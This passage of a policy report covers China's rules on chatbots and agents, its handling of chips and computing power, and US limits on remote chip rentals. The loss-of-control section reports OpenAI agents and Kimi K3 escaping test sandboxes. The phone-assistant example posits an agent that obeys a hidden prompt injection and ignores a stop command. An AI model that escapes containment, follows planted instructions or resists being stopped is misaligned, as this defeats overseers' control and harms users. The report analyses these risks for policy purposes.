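The biggest chatbot companies removed the features most likely to fall under the measures. According to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, Tencent's Yuanbao did so in June. Alibaba's Qwen set removal dates of 10 July for its human-like characters and 15 July for other agent features, and ByteDance's Doubao, which had more than 300 million monthly users, chose 15 July. Chinese apps often call these custom characters "agents" (智能体), but most were personas to chat with, and development of agents that carry out tasks continued after the shutdowns.

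The measures don't ban custom characters for adults, so the companies went further than they had to, probably because one companion feature could have brought a general chatbot under the rules on age checks, emergency contacts and reminders. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance could confine those duties to a smaller product.

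Compliance may not have been the only reason. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice cited a "product adjustment". It also quotes an industry observer, Liu Dingding, who suggested that the companies wanted to spend less on features that earned little. But it is very unlikely that three competitors reached that conclusion independently in the weeks before the measures took effect.

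Doubao users could export their characters and conversations until ByteDance deleted them on 15 October. Some users complained on the social network Weibo about losing long-standing companions. The measures require providers to give notice before ending a service, but have no rule on how to end a relationship that a user has come to depend on.

### A phone assistant that shops and pays

Suppose a phone maker offers an assistant that can open other apps. A user asks it to order dinner for four people for under RMB 200. It reads the user's address, compares restaurants in a delivery app, places an order and pays. Item 22 of the agent policy encourages agents like this for online shopping and bill payment, and calls for them to work across apps and devices.

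| What the assistant does | Binding AI or cybersecurity duties | What the agent policy adds as guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in text or speech | Filing or registration of the public service; labels on generated content | Compliance with law and mainstream social values |
| Reads the address and order history | Consent; collection of necessary data only; network security | Better privacy protection and permission management |
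| Obeys a hidden instruction in a restaurant's listing | Repair of known security defects, if this weakness counts as one | Tools to detect attacks and abnormal behaviour |
| Places the order and pays | No specific duty for agents | Clear limits on authorisation; final say for the user |
| Orders twelve dinners and ignores a command to stop | No specific duty for agents | Ability to intervene, block and recover |
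| Acts as the user's companion between orders | Human-like interaction measures | Safeguards against dependence in minors and elderly people |

The binding duties mainly cover conversations and data, and few apply to an assistant's actions. If a phone assistant overspends by ordering twelve dinners, the user may have a claim under ordinary contract or consumer law, and the payment company must follow its own industry's rules. But the overspending alone doesn't mean the phone maker has broken an AI-specific duty. The filing tests don't help much here because they check a model's answers rather than its purchases.

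The policy also leaves unclear what the final say would mean for a payment. A strict reading would require the user to confirm every purchase, which would make the assistant much less useful. On a looser reading, the user could set a monthly budget and cancel the permission at any time. The user would also need a way to recover money from completed payments. Item 11 doesn't settle which tier the assistant falls into. Regulators could treat it as a financial service, with testing and possible recalls, or as an everyday consumer product that its maker assesses itself.

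### Does China regulate loss of control?

Chinese officials have acknowledged since at least September 2024 that humans could lose control of AI. The Standard reports that the first AI Safety Governance Framework, from that month, said a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

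The 2025 version otherwise kept the structure of the first and built on it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the framework as a roadmap for future standards and see in it growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. If they are right, the framework's effect depends on whether the committee that wrote it turns these concerns into standards companies must meet.

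Officials became more specific in September 2026. The CAC's Wang Lihong warned about models that attack real systems, a risk that goes well beyond an assistant exceeding its permissions. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His warning was mainly about foreign models and would justify stronger network defences even if Chinese developers had perfect control of their own systems.

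The documents differ widely in what they require of developers:

| Document | Treatment of loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 versions | Describes self-copying and power-seeking AI | Not binding |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Lists loss of operational control as a security risk | Steers officials |
| Software industry standard on agent behaviour, October 2025 | Sets security requirements for agents' actions | Voluntary |
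| Mandatory national standard on agent safety | In drafting as of September 2026 | Binding once issued and in force |
| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | May require outside experts to review highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings | Binding |
| Human-like interaction measures, 2026 | Concern harm to users, not control of the system | Binding |

The ethics review is the closest existing duty, but it sets a procedure and doesn't require a developer to show that it can stop its model. The industry standard in the table, the China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), applies only to companies that choose to adopt it.

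The planned national standard could change this more than any other document. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters it would be the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world. Reuters gave no date for a draft or for adoption. The standard's effect will depend largely on its tests. If it required only logs and permission prompts, it would help the user who wanted four dinners but do little about a model that breaks out of a test environment.

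Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. The official texts support the first point. They also show how far the priorities differ, because the most explicit passages about loss of control are in non-binding documents.

Geopolitechs is more sceptical about how much weight the government gives the issue. It describes the approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way" and finds that catastrophic risk isn't central to the policy. It also reports that many Chinese experts consider American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic because the scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down.

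This argument works well for the shopping assistant, since a spending limit of RMB 200 caps the damage even if the model behaves badly. It is weaker for frontier models that can hack, because they may be able to get around the limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the model repository Hugging Face. Kimi K3 also bypassed its British sandbox, and neither it nor the OpenAI agents had unlimited resources. Both cases are evidence that access controls can fail, but not that a model could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

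China could delay the launch of AI agents before it has a binding standard, as happened in 2023 when companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But a delayed launch would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, which escaped during testing.

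## How the state steers chips and computing power at home

Filing and product rules apply when a company wants to release a model. Computing power matters earlier, because a laboratory can't train a frontier model without enough chips. The state steers the supply of chips, sites and electricity, mainly for industrial reasons. It has published no computing quotas for individual laboratories and requires no licence for a large training run. Its controls on supply don't depend on what a model can do, so they currently affect how fast Chinese laboratories advance more than how safe their models are.

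### The levers and who holds them

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law supports computing infrastructure only in general terms. The practical influence comes from eight other levers.

| Lever | Who decides | Authority | What a company gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of data centres | Provincial and local development commissions, within NDRC plans | Rules on project approval and energy review | Permission to build |
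| Conditions on state funding | The bodies that provide the money | Unpublished guidance, according to Reuters | Public money, in return for using only Chinese AI chips |
| Security review of Chinese chips | A state technology security body | Government security requirements | Access for the chipmaker to high-security customers |
| Import approval and customs checks | NDRC and MIIT, according to press reports; customs at the border | No published rule on Nvidia chips | Foreign chips, or a long wait for them |
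| Window guidance on Nvidia | CAC and other agencies, according to press reports | None published | Loss of planned orders |
| Cheap power | Local governments | Local policies | Lower running costs |
| Compute vouchers | Cities and provinces | Local subsidy measures | Part of the cost of renting computing power |
| National computing network | NDRC, MIIT and National Data Administration | Published plans | Customers for a data centre's capacity, which it must report |

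The published measures mostly offer companies something. The measures that deny them something rest largely on unpublished guidance.

The strictest requirement to use domestic chips is among those the state has not published. The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that new data centres with any state funding may use only Chinese AI chips. A company that pays for its own data centre has more choice, but it still has to get any foreign chips into the country.

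Security reviews also favour Chinese chips, though less openly. In May 2026 nine AI chips from Chinese makers, including Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a state review that makes them eligible for sectors with higher security requirements, according to 星岛头条's *中国据报未来5年投资2万亿建全国数据中心 八成技术用华为 赶走Nvidia* (2026). Customers in those sectors can now buy Chinese chips, as the government prefers, without judging the chips' security themselves.

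### Sites, power and vouchers

A large data centre needs an energy review, usually from a provincial or local development commission, before construction begins. National policy also directs new centres towards eight hub regions under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which moves computing work from the east to places with more available power. New centres in the hubs have a target of 80 per cent green electricity, according to the National Energy Administration's 2026 report on AI and energy. Data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and the administration expects them to use 800 billion by 2030, about 6 per cent of China's electricity consumption. In the Inner Mongolia hub, data centres' electricity use has grown by about two-thirds a year.

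Local governments compete for this business. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, offers computing subsidies and rewards for electricity use, and has set up a RMB 2 billion fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure (张 and 徐, 2026). The city is still seeking lower electricity prices and permission to connect data centres directly to green power, so it evidently can't grant either on its own. Chongqing's plan of June 2026 supports companies that build clusters of 10,000 or more chips in Xinjiang, where energy is plentiful, to serve customers in Chongqing.

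Compute vouchers pay part of a customer's bill for rented computing power. SMM (2026), a market data service, compares three schemes. A draft scheme from Langfang, near Beijing, would cover half the cost, up to RMB 1 million a year for each organisation. Heilongjiang province pays up to half, with a limit of RMB 4 million, and Guizhou pays 30 per cent.

These sums help a small company but hardly matter to a frontier laboratory. Langfang's yearly budget for compute vouchers is RMB 10 million, or about $1.5 million. That is roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek says it spent on V3's final training run, and current models need far more computing power. In Hubei, the main users of computing power, judging by voucher claims, are in chip design, health care, scientific innovation and animation, 聯合新聞網 reported in November 2026. Vouchers therefore spread the use of AI and help fill local data centres,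 but they give officials little influence over DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### The national computing network

The national computing network is meant to connect data centres across the country so that customers can rent capacity from any of them. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that a top-level decision in April placed it among "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics. The idea dates back to at least 2023, the year of a policy cited in the MIIT's action plan on connecting computing resources. The plan calls for connecting most of the country's public computing capacity by 2028.

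A data centre that joins receives an identification code from a national node and follows common technical standards and trading rules, according to a Shanghai notice on industry nodes. Another Shanghai notice requires suppliers on the city's platform to report the type and amount of their computing power and to serve local customers reliably. Companies apply to join, so a laboratory with its own cluster can apparently stay out. The official position also leaves room for private operators. In June 2026 an NDRC spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

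So far the network contains about 14 per cent of the country's computing power for AI. China had 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, according to 聯合新聞網, and the national platform had brought together 362 of them. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Much of the rest presumably belongs to large companies that use it themselves.

The network is also better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. CCTV, the state broadcaster, reports that data can travel between the hubs in about 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a chatbot. But during training, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and such delays would leave them idle much of the time. A laboratory training a frontier model therefore needs one very large cluster, or a few close together, more than access to many small ones.

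The state is also encouraging large clusters of AI chips. The MIIT's telecoms plan for 2026–2030 calls for the "orderly" deployment of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more chips and for more work on adapting them to domestic processors. In August 2026 CCTV reported that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips had begun operating in Zhengzhou. If the state later wanted to regulate large training runs, the network's reporting system would help it find the clusters capable of them, but the state would still need other records to learn what a customer had trained there.

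### The reported $295 billion plan

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about RMB 2 trillion ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. According to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026), state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and connect them by 2028. Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, such as AI chips. Most of the money would come from government debt and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital.

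The total doesn't include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. It was also unclear how their data centres would fit into the network, according to 香港01's *彭博︰內地擬斥2萬億人民幣建數據中心 8成晶片用華為擠走Nvidia*.

By early December 2026, no official announcement appears to have confirmed the plan, which Bloomberg's sources described as being in early discussion. The government has adopted the goal of a national network, but apparently not this budget or the 80 per cent share. At a press conference on 31 July, the NDRC said it was preparing a special plan or implementation scheme for each of the six networks, as 刘 (2026) reports in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*. The NDRC also cited an outside estimate of RMB 4 trillion in new direct investment in computing by 2030, twice Bloomberg's figure. In October a Party commission issued a national plan for information technology that calls for faster construction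 of the network and for high-performance AI chips. 天极网's summary of that plan, *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发，部署 6G 商用与全国一体化算力网*, mentions no required share of domestic technology.

The RMB 2 trillion figure wasn't entirely new either. 鉅亨網's *25兆元人民幣規模 中國啟動「六張網」超級基建* (2026) forecasts the same total investment in the computing network over five years. The domestic share in Bloomberg's report is more important, but its meaning is uncertain. An 80 per cent minimum for chips would relax the older guidance, which, if it still applies, restricts state-funded centres to Chinese AI chips. Both rules could apply at once if the 80 per cent covers all technology, including memory and network equipment.

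### Four Nvidia chips, four official responses

Chinese officials have handled each Nvidia chip separately, and almost entirely out of public view.

| Chip | Published Chinese act | Reports from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | CAC summons of Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged backdoors | Directive in August 2025 to stop buying |
| RTX Pro 6000D | No published restriction | CAC instruction in September 2025 to stop buying and cancel orders |
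| H200 | No published restriction | Limited approvals for training; about 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong in November 2026 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | No published permission | Signal in September 2026 that officials might allow purchases |

Nvidia made the H20, a weaker chip, to meet American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. The CAC then publicly demanded an explanation of possible backdoors in the chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that a directive from Beijing in August led companies to stop buying the H20 on security grounds. About 700,000 chips intended for China sat unused.

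The window guidance that the Financial Times reported in September 2025, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, concerned the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made only for China. Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips* adds that Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed. In the same week, China publicly announced that Nvidia had broken competition law with a deal five years earlier, but that finding didn't restrict what Chinese companies could buy.

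The H200 was a harder case because it is much more powerful. After the American government said in December 2025 that it would allow sales, the NDRC and MIIT asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and for what purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials also considered a proposal to make buyers take a fixed ratio of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). There is no public evidence that they adopted it.

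CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, gives the best account of what happened next. In July, officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. The government wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference (running a finished model). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. This is the nearest thing to a per-company quota, but it covers only one imported chip and no published rule supports it.

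About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory, because the government hadn't approved imports on a large scale. The MIIT and NDRC didn't respond to Reuters. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

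The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation chip that can run language models but is less powerful than the H200. The government had signalled that it might let some companies buy it, according to two people cited in Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. Orders reached about 6 million chips, worth roughly $70 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026). Buyers expected to receive only about 1 per cent of their orders within four months because Nvidia couldn't make enough. One buyer estimated deliveries of about 700,000 by the end of 2027, according to Exame's *Clientes chineses esperam receber só 1% dos chips Nvidia encomendados* (2026).

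The signal on the RTX Pro 5500, which is best suited to inference, came only two months after officials had reportedly asked companies to use Chinese chips for that work. The most likely explanation is that domestic supply fell short. Officials can easily reverse unpublished guidance because they have no rule to repeal, but this makes it hard for laboratories to plan a cluster that takes a year to build.

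### A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Huawei chips

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about thirty times the size of DeepSeek-V3's and is a threshold in some American laws on frontier models. The time it takes depends on four quantities:

days = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × number of chips × 86,400)

The Ascend 950DT is the training version of Huawei's current chip. The related 950PR mainly handles the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's input, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, an article on the Russian technology site MegaObzor, puts the 950DT's peak speed at about 1 petaflop (10¹⁵ operations per second) with eight-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast with four-bit numbers, but developers usually need more precision than that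 for training.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a cluster achieves in practice, after time lost to waiting for data and recovering from faults. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that its cluster achieved about a sixth of the Nvidia H800's peak eight-bit speed. The table uses 15 per cent as a cautious assumption and 30 per cent as an optimistic one, with every chip working on the same run throughout.

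| Ascend 950DT chips | Days at 15% utilisation | Days at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 772 | 386 |
| 100,000 | 77 | 39 |
| 160,000 | 48 | 24 |

For 100,000 chips at 30 per cent, the calculation is 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 100,000 × 86,400), or about 39 days. The last row uses the number of chips that MegaObzor reports DeepSeek has ordered. The site says DeepSeek intends them for inference in a single data centre, so the row shows what the order could do rather than what DeepSeek plans.

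China had 42 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips in 2025, according to the National Energy Administration. A centre with just over 10,000 chips would need more than a year for this run even at 30 per cent utilisation, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. With 100,000 chips the run becomes practical. The hardest part would be keeping so many chips working together, which the formula accounts for only through the utilisation figure.

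### How far domestic chips have come

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips would use more than an eighth of that output. Many of the chips have gone to a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is one of the largest in China. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

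At a conference in November 2026, Liu Wenqiang of a government-linked research institute said that Chinese AI accelerators had increased their share of China's market in 2025. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc tăng cường tự chủ trong ngành công nghiệp điện toán* (2026) reports the claim without a percentage. Any increase is hard to attribute to Chinese policy, because American export controls were removing Nvidia's best chips from the market at the same time.

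Some buyers, including public institutions, still choose Nvidia. A university procurement result dated 21 October 2026 listed two H200 cards at RMB 437,350 each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The purchase was small, but the university is unlikely to have published it if it thought the government had banned the chip outright. The very large orders for the RTX Pro 5500 are stronger evidence that big companies would buy more Nvidia chips if they could.

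State support has also paid for some data centres that laboratories can't use well. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, wrote in November that companies set up by local governments had bought low-end and mid-range chips that couldn't meet the demands of large models. etnet quotes its warning that such projects could leave local governments in debt. The newspaper blamed officials who rushed into the industry before they knew who the customers would be. 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) cites a research institute's finding that only seven provinces had filled more than 75 per cent of their data-centre racks. National capacity figures therefore overstate what is available for frontier training.

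Chinese chips have succeeded at inference but struggled with the more complex work of training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). In June 2026 the Shenzhen government claimed that a Huawei-led team had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The work adjusted all the parameters, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is a serious engineering achievement, but post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less computing than the main training run.

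DeepSeek's next model, V5, would be a much harder test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the training plan to a 3 November report in STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the Ascend 950 as the core training hardware. Later in November, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that training on Ascend was already under way. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek had begun with smaller runs, but the company has confirmed neither.

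DeepSeek has openly worked with Huawei on the software this would require. In September the two companies described joint work on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, covering both calculation and communication between chips. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean Huawei has matched Nvidia's hardware or displaced its CUDA software. The system is also far smaller than one with 100,000 chips. If V5 appears, the most useful evidence would be a technical report like the one for V3, stating the type of chip and the number of chip-hours.

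### Does forced substitution slow the laboratories?

Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3 per cent in 2025, less than planned. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors this was because the company couldn't buy enough AI chips. 中国证券报 (2026) quotes a senior Tencent executive as saying the company had never had quite enough computing infrastructure. According to the Wall Street Journal, DeepSeek has limited its chatbot since mid-November to free capacity for training, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the newspaper that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research.

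American restrictions caused much of this shortage, including new limits on the use of data centres abroad. The H200s in Hong Kong are the clearest case in which the Chinese government added to it. Each has a peak speed of about 2 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, roughly twice that of Huawei's 950DT. By this measure, the 600,000 waiting chips equal about 1.2 million Huawei chips, or more than a year and a half of production at the rate Huawei plans for 2026. The H200's practical advantage is probably larger for training, because most laboratories have built their software around Nvidia's.

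Defenders of substitution reply that Chinese chips will improve only if Chinese companies use them. In Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026), the industry analyst Ma Jihua argues that customers' experience helps chipmakers fix their hardware and software, and that income from inference can pay for better training chips. The article's main example is a SenseTime model that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported on the day of its release. This is real progress for inference but provides little evidence about training. The article also cites a research institute as saying that moving models between chips remains costly.

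Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 strengthens the defenders' case. A laboratory that had planned its next model around large H200 imports would have lost its supplier in November, even if the Chinese government had allowed the imports. Beijing may prefer slower progress on chips it controls to faster progress that a foreign government or company can interrupt.

Huawei already sells everything it can make, which weakens this argument. American controls on chipmaking equipment limit its output, so it couldn't make another 100,000 Ascends to replace 100,000 blocked H200s. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Wall Street Journal that losing American technology could push Chinese companies to take domestic chips more seriously, but that progress would "take a while".

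Restrictions probably do more to improve software, since engineers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to make Huawei's work. They could have this effect without keeping out every H200. A laboratory could train its current model on Nvidia chips while preparing the next one for Ascend, which is roughly what the limited approvals of July 2026 allowed. A successful V5 would show that the software is ready for frontier training, but it wouldn't increase how many chips Huawei can make.

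## Dependence on computing abroad and the US restrictions

Until November 2026, a Chinese laboratory could avoid both the shortage of Huawei chips and Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times says that many laboratories trained models in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia because they still relied on Nvidia hardware for the intensive early stage of training. Most of the tools that the Chinese state uses at home don't apply to this computing power, but an American rule now restricts it.

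### How the rentals worked

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 it extended the restrictions to chips shipped to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, so that Chinese companies couldn't order through foreign affiliates. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule didn't specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had also advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent time on the restricted chips.

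Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the American export rules of January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. ByteDance also rented computing power from American cloud providers, including Oracle and Google.

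A Beijing laboratory might rent 5,000 Nvidia H100s in Malaysia from a cloud company, perhaps from Singapore, that owns the chips and may have borrowed money to buy them. The laboratory would send over its data and training software, run the cluster remotely and copy the finished weights home. It would own the weights, even while they were on the cloud company's machines during training.

Three countries' laws apply to this arrangement. American export rules still apply to the chips while they are abroad. Malaysian law covers the building and its operator. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese law applies to the laboratory and restricts sending important data and personal information abroad. Chinese officials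 can question the laboratory's managers, but they can't inspect the machines or cut the power. They regain a formal check only when the laboratory wants to offer the model to the public in mainland China.

### How much of the computing power is abroad

Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that data centres abroad supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report her estimate in *Jensen Huang is back* but do not explain how she reached it. Any such figure is uncertain because rentals through intermediaries are hard to count.

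Two other numbers allow a rough check. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected before the new rule that Chinese firms would be able to use the equivalent of about one million H100s abroad at the end of 2026. China's reported total for AI computing at home was 2,592 exaflops in September. If that total counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, since each H100 peaks at about one petaflop for such operations. The share abroad would then be 1 million out of 3.6 million, or about 28 per cent.

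The two figures match closely partly by chance, because one is a projection and the other may use a different unit. The domestic total also overstates the computing power available for frontier training, so the overseas share of suitable computing power is probably higher than 30 per cent.

The think tank had expected overseas capacity to reach 2.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. If the US enforces its rule strictly, Chinese firms will lose more in planned growth than in existing capacity.

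### What the American rule requires

The Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS is still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Under the main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule counts Hong Kong as part of China and treats Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, in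 the same way. If a centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips must obtain the licence.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 or H200 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to about 750 of these chips:

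12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750

This is enough for research but far too little for a frontier model. Training DeepSeek's V3 on 750 H100s, which calculate about as fast as the H800s DeepSeek used, would have taken about five months. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about thirteen years.

A laboratory can't avoid the threshold by splitting one training run between several sites, because the rule adds together "linked data centres" that share resources or workloads. The laboratory might still stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected centres to answer users' questions, since the centres don't need to work together for that.

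The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The American government considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high in these countries. The table shows how both requirements apply to invented cases. It draws on Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

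| Case | Licence |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a Japanese data centre that will rent 5,000 H100s to Moonshot | Required |
| The Japanese centre will rent only 500 H100s to Moonshot and has no other Chinese customers | Not required |
| A Singapore start-up rents 5,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese company | Required |
| A centre has rented 5,000 H100s to ByteDance since 2025 to train language models | Required within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if the rental is to continue |
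| A Japanese centre only runs ByteDance's video recommendations | Not required, but BIS must receive a report |
| A supplier ships chips to a Malaysian company's centre in Malaysia that has no Chinese customers | Required because of the country |
| A supplier ships chips to an American company's centre in Malaysia that has no Chinese customers | Not required, but BIS must receive monthly reports |

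The exception for commercial recommender systems is especially valuable to ByteDance, because its video apps rely on recommendations. It is also hard to police, since a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. Shipments in transit on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so large rentals could still be approved.

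Lawyers question whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals. The agency maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which will probably surprise many companies in China and South-east Asia, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation. Still, a data centre that wants more Nvidia chips has good reason to comply without waiting for a court ruling. Under the rule, existing centres that continue without a licence risk future export restrictions, and countries that tolerate evasion risk penalties such as import restrictions.

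American policy still allows some direct sales. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American users, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users. Under these terms, a Chinese company might obtain a licensed chip at home more easily than it could rent a large cluster abroad. But Beijing's import approvals and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 have blocked most of these sales.

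### First effects on Chinese developers

Lenders and suppliers reacted before the 90 days ended. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told them that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

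Reuters has the most detailed account of the effects on the laboratories, in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*:

- Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model.
- Moonshot warned that losing computing power abroad could stretch its main release cycle from six months to more than a year.
- Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to two unnamed sources. One source said it had planned to spend at least RMB 30 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027.
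- Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

Only the first of these had already happened, and the rule may not be its only cause. Chinese laboratories were short of computing power before November, and a large model can fall behind schedule for many reasons. Whether Moonshot's warning comes true depends on how much capacity it loses. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance haven't settled how much money to move because they don't yet know how strictly the US will enforce the rule, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that "it sets everyone back in China."

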